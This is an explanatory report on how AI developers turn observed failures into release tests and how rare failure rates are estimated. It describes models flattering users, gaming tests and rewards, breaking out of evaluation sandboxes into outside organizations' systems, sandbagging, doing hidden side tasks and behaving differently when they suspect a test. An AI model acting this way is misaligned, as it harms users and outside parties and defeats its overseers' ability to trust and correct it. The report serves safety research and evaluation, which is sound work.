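Researchers have no agreed definition of an AI incident. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, and an issue as a flaw that can lead to an incident in some circumstances. A sensible start date for measuring how long a failure takes to become a test is the first published incident or issue, even if it was a laboratory result that harmed nobody.

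The end date here is the date of the first release for which a developer published results from a test for the failure. In the six stages from report to rule, a failure is "written" once the test is in the developer's standard set of tests, and "enforced" once a bad result can stop a release.

A failure can be rare for two reasons. The elicitation probability, p, is the chance that a given prompt produces a given behavior when the model's response is sampled. If the conditions for a failure arise in a share q of conversations, and p is the average for prompts that meet those conditions, the share of all conversations with the failure is:

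f = q × p

The two failures in this table (invented figures) are equally rare overall:

| | Failure A | Failure B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations with the right conditions (q) | All | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of failure under those conditions (p) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 |
| Share of all conversations that fail (f) | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Failures expected in 1,000 ordinary test conversations | 0.05 | 0.05 |
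| Failures expected in 1,000 tests with the right conditions | 0.05 | 500 |

A test of 1,000 ordinary conversations has about a 5% chance of showing either failure. To find failure A, the developer needs a far larger sample. Failure B is easy to find once someone thinks of the conditions that trigger it, much as the Millennium Bridge swayed reliably once enough people walked on it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, makes a similar distinction in its *Risk Report* (2026) for misalignment, meaning behavior that conflicts with the developer's intentions. The report treats pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It lists as a limitation that the second kind may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

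### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic gave models short biographies of invented users and then asked for an opinion. On some subjects, the largest models sided with the user's likely view more than 90% of the time. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants. The likely cause they identified was that people who rate answers for training sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one. Sycophancy was common in these tests, but conversations in which it did real damage were rare.

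On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt. It began withdrawing the update the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

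The update had passed several kinds of checks, but none of them measured sycophancy. Automated tests covered personality and skills such as math and coding. Safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. Experts tried the model by hand, and OpenAI compared it with the old model in a trial with a small group of ordinary users. Some of the experts felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the trial users liked it, and OpenAI released it.

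User trials are poor at detecting sycophancy because flattery tends to please the people rating it. The training had the same weakness, since OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check, though each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

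OpenAI researchers were already working on related problems, including emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not part of the release process. After the withdrawal, the company promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch. Until then, it had used its measurements of hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI did not say what score would block a launch, so outsiders cannot easily tell how strict the new rule is.

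In August 2025, OpenAI published sycophancy scores in GPT-5's system card, the report on testing that a developer publishes with a model. This was two years and eight months after the paper by Perez and colleagues, but only three and a half months after the bad update. The step to "written" took longest, about a year and a half from the 2023 explanation to OpenAI's promise of a test. The public failure led OpenAI to add methods from earlier research to its release process.

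### Users in mental distress

The first reports of harm to users in distress came from newspapers and lawsuits. In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man had died by suicide after weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app Chai. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, parents in California sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

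These cases are hard to interpret. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have many users in crisis, and a transcript can show that a chatbot responded badly without showing that a better response would have changed the outcome. But a developer can test how its chatbot responds to users in crisis without knowing what caused the outcome in any of these cases.

OpenAI's release tests had long covered suicide and self-harm, but the company acknowledged in a post that its systems had not always behaved as intended in sensitive situations. It named long conversations as one area where it had to strengthen its safeguards. A test can cover a hazard and still miss the conditions in which it arises. The British footbridge check of 2000 had the same gap, since it covered one walker but not a crowd.

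On October 27, 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how often such conditions arise:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(For suicide, the figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages is broader.)

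These percentages describe the users' situation (q in the formula above), not how often the model responded badly. With 500 million weekly users, 0.07% is 350,000 people and 0.15% is 750,000. OpenAI warned that the estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

The company also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline tests for future models. It then ran the new tests on the version of GPT-5 from August 15, which it had released without them. The scores in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) are the share of answers that did not break its policies:

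| Test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health (new) | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Self-harm, intent (existing) | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Self-harm, instructions (existing) | 80.5% | 89.0% |

The August model did much worse on the subjects that OpenAI had not been testing. Part of this gap arises because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its existing models handled poorly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The October scores may also be somewhat too high, because OpenAI used the same written guides to teach the model good answers and to track its performance.

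Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated scores showed. They judged that the October model gave 39% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the automated scores compare two versions of GPT-5. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time, so even a perfect test would lack a set of correct answers that all clinicians accept.

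OpenAI has since widened the conditions it tests. By October 2025 it had a test set of difficult long conversations based on real situations. In 2026 it also tested performance across several conversations, where signs of danger may be spread out.

The new tests came two years and seven months after the Belgian report. "Quantified" was the slowest stage, because OpenAI published its prevalence figures only at the end of that period. The tests followed the California lawsuit by two months, but the lawsuit did not start the work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, before the lawsuit, it said it was developing better measures of how its models handled distress. Public harm probably did the most to prompt action, though regulators were also paying attention. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in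 October.

### Gaming of tests and rewards

A model games a test when it scores well without doing the task as intended. If the score is also the reward used in training, researchers call this reward hacking. In December 2016, OpenAI described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. The program circled and hit the same targets instead of finishing the race, because this earned more points. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna of the AI company DeepMind published a list of such cases, which grew to several dozen.

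The list made it hard to doubt that the failure was real, and the failure was simple to explain, because a score only approximates what the designer wants. But a list of failures doesn't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the runs in which the program behaved as intended. Most of the cases also came from games and simulations, so no developer had a product to hold back because of them.

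This changed when companies began training language models to write code by rewarding them for passing automated checks. Some models learned to pass the checks without solving the problem, a behavior called reward hacking. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to use shortcuts or loopholes on tasks susceptible to them. Its system card for Claude 4 included rates of reward hacking.

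By April 2026, Anthropic was also measuring the behavior in models that operate a computer through its graphical interface. When the prompt discouraged cheating, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 31.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 20.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 3.8%, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview. Telling the two older models not to cheat therefore did not reliably stop them. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, has separate sections on reward hacking during training and on impossible tasks, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

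Eight years and five months passed between the boat race and the Claude 4 card, and the "quantified" stage was again the slowest. Neglect does not explain all of the delay, because in 2016 no widely used product was trained in a way that made the failure matter. Claude Sonnet 3.7 came out in February 2025, three months before the card, and soon annoyed programmers by writing code just to pass tests. The problem grew with the technology, as Sibly and Walker found with bridges.

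This failure moved through the stages without a public disaster or a law because of research and commercial interest. A coding model that fakes its results is a worse product. Cheating also makes a developer's other measurements less reliable, since a model that cheats on a test can seem more capable than it is.

### Agents outside their test environment

Developers test a model's hacking skills by having it attack practice targets in a closed environment. In September 2024, OpenAI's system card for its o1 models described a run in which the practice target was not working and the model got around this by using a part of the test system it was not supposed to use. The incident affected nobody outside the company.

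On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had left a closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in 6 of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. The two that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the intrusions.

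In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The company's first search had missed a set of records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

Six in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. The rate was much higher when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. The two samples cover different models and tasks, so the ratio between their rates means little, but they suggest that the failure was rare in the first sample mainly because the conditions that lead to it were rare.

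On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe that the real systems were part of the exercise. By September, having learned more, it had concluded that this explanation relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing and for being willing to risk harm to complete a task.

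The remedy depends on what caused the incidents. Closing the internet connection would be enough if they were only operational failures, but if the models' behavior was also a cause, a developer has to test how the models behave when a barrier fails. After the Key Bridge collapse, US investigators similarly asked for stronger bridges as well as more reliable ships.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that earlier system cards had described milder forms of both faults. Those cases did not prompt Anthropic to test for the combination that led to the incidents, in which signs of a simulation were mixed with signs of reality and the exercise had no solution within its limits. Vaughan's theory that people grow used to near misses may apply here, but it is also possible that nobody had thought of this combination.

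New tests quickly followed the incidents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, has a section on attempted attacks outside the permitted scope. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

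In November, Anthropic published results from a different test, which used a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running software). Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The drop is good evidence of progress under the test's conditions, but weaker evidence about real systems, partly because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

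The new tests came two years after the o1 system card and six weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. The first stage, "observed", took longest. Anthropic had a record of the January incident for about seven months before anyone found it. Unlike the oil companies that deleted many rogue wave readings as instrument errors, Anthropic had kept its data but had not looked closely enough. Tests followed because the failure harmed outsiders and because one company chose to disclose it, which led another to search its own records. Regulation played no visible part in the first weeks.

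### The four delays side by side

| Failure | First published report | Triggering event | First published results from a dedicated test | Delay from first report | Delay from trigger | Slowest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | December 2022 | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | August 2025 | 2 years 8 months | 3.5 months | Written |
| Harm to users in distress | March 2023 | California lawsuit, August 2025 | October 2025 | 2 years 7 months | 2 months | Quantified |
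| Gaming of tests | December 2016 | No single event | May 2025 | 8 years 5 months | Not applicable | Quantified |
| Agents outside their test environment | September 2024 | OpenAI's disclosure, July 2026 | September 2026 | 2 years | 6 weeks | Observed |

The start dates are debatable, as they were for bridges and waves. For users in distress, for example, the delay is counted from an incident with a chatbot made by Chai, not OpenAI, and counting from the first lawsuit against Character.AI would shorten it to one year. Each end date applies to a single developer, so another company may have tested earlier or may still not test at all.

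AI developers react faster than standards committees mainly because one company trains the model, runs the tests and decides on the release. Hydro-Québec could change its grid soon after the 1989 blackout for a similar reason. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a test that applies only to new models soon covers most use, whereas existing bridges can remain exempt from a new rule for decades.

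A drawback of this speed is that the developer can also decide what a bad result means, and a failure can have a routine test without a limit that blocks a release. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic released it anyway. That may have been reasonable, since the instructions the model receives on Anthropic's own website improved the results.

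### Tests that came before any incident

All four failures became well known because something went wrong or because researchers collected examples. A fairer sample would also include failures that developers tested for before they occurred in public.

Biological weapons are the clearest case of developers testing for a harm before it was known to have happened. In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described experts who had probed whether the model could help someone make dangerous chemicals or biological agents. At the time, there was no publicly known attack with a biological weapon built with a model's help. Such tests also affect which safeguards a model is released with. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore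 released the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous model.

Developers also test for deception that they have not yet seen in use. Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.1 sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on tests of dangerous abilities, and whether it could complete a hidden side task without detection. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored the model's use inside the company, but the model was among the most capable it had tested at hidden side tasks. Anthropic took this skill as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

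These hazards had tests before anyone had observed them because someone reasoned that the harm would be severe, much as nuclear engineers choose design basis events. Tests for milder failures had to wait for evidence. OpenAI's blocking tests in early 2025 covered malicious users, but sycophancy had no release test, although specialists had measured it for more than two years. This order makes sense if a developer ranks hazards by their worst outcome, but it leaves out less severe harms that affect many more people.

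Early tests can measure the wrong thing. Anthropic had run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, well before the incidents of 2026. These tests measured whether a model could break into a system, but not whether it would stay within the limits of the exercise. The incidents happened during tests of this kind.

Some failures never become public because a developer finds and fixes them first. One that nearly stayed private involved Mythos 5.1, when an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw to read files beyond its test environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it for transparency. Companies do not have to publish every such case, so the share of failures they catch before any incident is unknown.

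## Estimating how often a rare AI failure will occur

A developer may test a model a few thousand times before people use it billions of times. Even if the model never fails in testing, it could still fail hundreds of thousands of times in use. To estimate that number more precisely, AI researchers have borrowed statistical methods from fields that study rare events, including the one engineers use to extrapolate from recorded floods and waves to more extreme ones.

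### What a clean test shows

Suppose a share f of all conversations with a model end in a certain failure, and the developer tests n conversations picked at random. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − f)^n. To find the highest f that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − f) = −3.0. For a small f, ln(1 − f) is almost exactly −f, so:

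f ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 1 in 3,300. At that rate, the model would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need to run 3 billion tests without a failure.

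If the test does show failures, the bound comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. When the expected number of failures in the test is λ, the chance of seeing k or fewer is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + … + λ^k/k!). Setting this to 5% and solving for λ gives the bounds for a test of 10,000 conversations:

| Failures in the test | Upper bound on λ | Upper bound on f | Upper bound on failures in a billion uses |
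|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1 in 3,300 | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 1 in 2,100 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 1 in 1,600 | 630,000 |

Finding one failure in 10,000 tests, rather than none, raises the upper bound by only about 60%, but it raises the 95% lower bound from zero to about 5,000 failures in a billion uses.

These bounds can be wrong in up to 1 test in 20. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) reports such a case, in a task simple enough that the true probability is known. A scheduler that chose at random had a 1 in 70 (1.43%) chance of succeeding on each attempt, but it failed all 256 attempts, which had a 2.5% chance of happening. The rule of three would have put the upper bound at 1.17%, below the true value. The study used a slightly wider interval, which reached 1.48% and so included the true value.

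A bigger problem is often that the tests are not independent. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 tests by sampling 100 prompts 100 times each. If the conditions for a failure arise in only 1 in 10,000 conversations, there is a 99% chance that none of the 100 prompts meets them, and repeating the prompts doesn't help. The six intrusions that Anthropic first reported in 141,006 test runs give an upper bound on the intrusion rate of about 1 in 11,900. But the intrusions involved only three outside organizations, so the runs were probably not independent and the true uncertainty is larger.

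### Forecasting from elicitation probabilities

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how likely each prompt is to cause a failure. Two prompts may both produce a harmless answer in a test, even though one would fail once in 100 samples and the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a sampled answer is a failure. They used the highest values of p in a small test to forecast how high p would get among many more prompts.

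Their method relies on extreme value theory. The averages of large samples tend to follow a bell curve, even if the individual values do not. The highest values of large samples behave similarly, and under fairly general conditions they follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, after converting each p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

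The score rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities. If S is the share of prompts with a score above ψ, a Gumbel tail means that ln S is close to a straight line for high scores:

ln S = aψ + b

One prompt in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so this score rises linearly with ln n. Equivalently, −ln p falls as a power of n, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. They justify the Gumbel assumption partly by analogy with how a model's training loss falls as computing power grows, so the best evidence for the method is the accuracy of its forecasts.

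For example, a developer measures p for 1,000 prompts (invented figures). The tenth-highest value, which about 1 prompt in 100 reaches, is 10^−8. The highest, which about 1 in 1,000 reaches, is 10^−4. Making the prompts ten times rarer has halved the exponent from 8 to 4. On a straight log-log line, the exponent halves again with each further factor of ten:

| Share of prompts that reach this p | Exponent | p | Basis |
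|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A test with one answer per prompt would almost certainly have shown no failures. Yet among 100,000 prompts, the worst prompt would cause a failure about 1 time in 10.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behavior. For misuse, they chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each question, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to get another model to reveal the answer. In most of these experiments, p was the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence or keyword, because this takes much less computation to calculate than the probability of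 any harmful answer. For misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000, or up to 500,000 for some forecasts. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts their average logarithmic errors into factors, so a factor of 10 means a forecast ten times too high or too low:

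| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell-curve baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p, misuse | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold, misuse | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one failure in use, misuse | 19 | 330 |
| Highest p, misaligned actions | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Share of prompts with p above a threshold, misaligned actions | 11 | 12,500 |

The baseline does badly because it describes typical prompts well but not extreme ones, much as linear theory made the Draupner crest look nearly impossible. An error factor of 47 is still large, but it mostly concerns tiny probabilities, and the average absolute error in the highest p was below 0.02. When the method used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the highest p for misuse 34% of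 the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

In a more realistic test, the team sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for dangerous information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when some prompt would elicit such information more than half the time.

A model can also be risky even if each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. If pᵢ is the probability that prompt i causes a failure, the chance of at least one failure in use is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). If people send 500,000 prompts and each has a 1 in a million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 39%.

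The largest of these deployments was small enough to test directly. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of prompts, but they did not test this. They also assumed that the test prompts come from the same mix as the prompts used in deployment.

### Few data points and a second population

The forecast depends on a few extreme values, as do engineers' extrapolations from records of waves and solar storms. In the worked example, if the highest measured p had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have dropped from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 90. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast less sensitive to any one of them, but ten is still very few. AI forecasts can also extrapolate much further. NERC extrapolated from its record by a factor of 5 to set the benchmark storm for the US grid, while going from 1,000 prompts to a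 billion is a factor of a million.

Any such extrapolation fails if the record is missing a separate population of events. Haver asked whether rogue waves were such a population. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found evidence of this problem in AI models. They took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tested. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

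Schwarzer and Niekum's analysis helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low. Random variation in the top ten scores tends to make the forecast too high because of how the method assigns a rarity to each score. If the tail curves instead of following a straight line, the error can go either way. Leaving out a kind of prompt makes the forecast too low. Jones and colleagues generated the misuse prompts for each question from the same instructions, so their tests were less likely to miss a kind of prompt than a test of real users would be.

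A test set can miss a kind of prompt even if that kind isn't very rare. In another of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that a computer had optimized against the model. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks. If common prompts tell us little about how the model responds to such attacks, a better formula will not make the forecast accurate.

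Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained the model to make the forecast more accurate. This reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 in the password experiment and also made the model safer. When they left out a safeguard, the forecast still improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. A developer who trains for predictability therefore has to check separately that the model is not becoming more dangerous.

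### Sampling the same prompt many times

Developers can run a model on the same prompt thousands of times, whereas engineers cannot rerun a storm. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this with 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

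Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each of those 100 is 1,000 times less likely under the original. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated rate of harmful answers from the original model is 100/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling for the same accuracy.

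In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues instead changed the model's weights and estimated probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For one group of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. They used small models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes another method, changing an answer a little at a time to reach rarer ones. When Yang and colleagues tried that method on events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, they found none of them.

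Importance sampling will also usually give too low an estimate if the altered model rarely produces one of the ways in which the original can fail. Each estimate applies only to the exact prompt tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the worst rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to about 1 in 5.

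In one test, estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst case among the other 70% well. But the split was random, so nearly every original request would have had rewordings in both groups. This made the test easier than real use, where users will also ask things that resemble nothing in the test set.

### Estimating across many prompts

Other methods vary the prompt. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's internal activations. Wu and Hilton established the true probabilities, which ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, by running tiny models on 4.3 billion random inputs per test. With only 65,536 runs, both methods beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling worked best. They still see a use for extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs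 that cause the failure, which may be too hard.

Evaluators can also estimate the probability of a rare failure by splitting it into a chain of more likely steps. If 1 prompt in 10 passes a mild threshold, and 1 in 10 of those passes a stricter one, four such steps give a probability of 1 in 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach and proposes a new way to score the estimates. Squared error is unsuitable because it gives nearly the same score to an estimate of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in a billion.

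Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied the same idea to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only prompts and answers. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often the models produce extremely long answers. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

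*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) presents a method that uses patterns in models' failures to estimate how often they occur. The method learns which inputs tend to cause errors, samples more of them, and weights the results to correct for the oversampling. For error rates of 0.1% to 0.01%, the standard errors were about 1% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million trials to reach that precision at the 0.01% rate.

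### Searching for failures and replaying conversations

Automated red teaming, in which software searches for prompts that make a model fail, can find failures that random sampling would miss. But it doesn't show how common those failures are, as Eshra and colleagues point out. In the formula f = q × p, a search can find prompts with a high p, but it doesn't measure q, the share of conversations in which people create such conditions. Bloom, an automated evaluation tool from 2025, measures how often a behavior occurs, but across scenarios it generates itself.

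Forecasts can make searches for failures more efficient. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between a cheap model and an expensive one for writing attack prompts. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the same model. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, it did so 79% of the time.

A developer can estimate q and p together by starting from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had an unreleased model write the next answer in past ChatGPT conversations. Graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the team compared the results with the rates after release. OpenAI now uses the method in its pre-release safety reviews.

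When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time. However, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product. A Poisson bound would not have covered the error, because it accounts only for sampling variation.

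The same simulated answers can reveal failures that nobody has listed. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of a simulated deployment would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it involves one fairly common behavior. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

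Simulated conversations are also harder than traditional tests for a model to distinguish from real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to make this distinction, it labeled at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a traditional test will underestimate p no matter how many times the developer runs it.

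### Records that go out of date

Collecting data for longer helps less with estimating AI failures than it does with ocean waves. A wave record from the 1990s is still useful to an engineer because the sea changes slowly, whereas AI models change within months and people keep finding new uses for them. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a misbehavior typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although system prompt changes complicate this comparison. They suspect that the most recent conversations would give better forecasts than a longer history.

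Outside evaluators generally can't see the private conversations that give the best evidence, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues tried a public substitute, WildChat, a set of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from uncommon ones, at least for ordinary chat.

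Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release. If the highest values start to rise, the developer gets a warning before the failure becomes common. Continued measurement would also reduce reliance on old data, though it would not help with a failure that does serious harm the first time it occurs.

### Failures that these methods cannot rate

All of these methods need a grader, often another AI model, that can recognize the failure. If a failure occurs once in a million answers, a hypothetical grader that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real failure. Deception is even harder to count. Williams and colleagues note that their graders often rely on the tested model's written reasoning to judge its intent, and future models may reason less openly.

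Determined attackers adapt their approach to the model's answers, so a failure rate measured on ordinary users does not describe an attacker's chance of success. A new ability, such as access to a new tool, can also create failures that no old conversation would trigger.

These estimates also don't cover long interactions. The simulations of ChatGPT use cover only the next answer, and Angell and colleagues tested single questions on models without extended reasoning. To estimate the rate over a whole conversation, researchers would also need a realistic model of how the user responds. For agents, they need to reproduce the files and services that the agent uses. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate these in OpenAI's internal coding sessions. When that model had enough information about the original session, a GPT-5.4 judge could not tell the imitation from the real session, but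 the comparison covered only the last turn.

Even when an agent fails every test of every step in a long task, the result can be hard to interpret. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start an agent at each step ten times and it always fails. They calculate how many attempts the agent could make in real use before the test no longer shows, with 97.5% confidence, that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The answer is at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent is no more likely to pass a step in real use than in the test, which the test cannot check.

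Some failures arise only when agents interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes miscoordination, such as one agent misunderstanding a task handed over by another, and propagation, in which an error or malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent. An elicitation probability applies to one prompt and one model, so it captures neither kind of failure. Whether these failures occur may also depend on how many agents are connected.

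## How AI safety frameworks and laws take in new failures

Even with a good estimate of how often a model fails, a developer is obliged to act only if the failure is covered by a text that binds the developer in some way, such as its own safety framework, a law or a formal standard. Company frameworks mainly cover catastrophes that a developer can measure in advance. The laws cover more, but most of the failures observed so far fall below at least one of their thresholds.

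### OpenAI's five conditions

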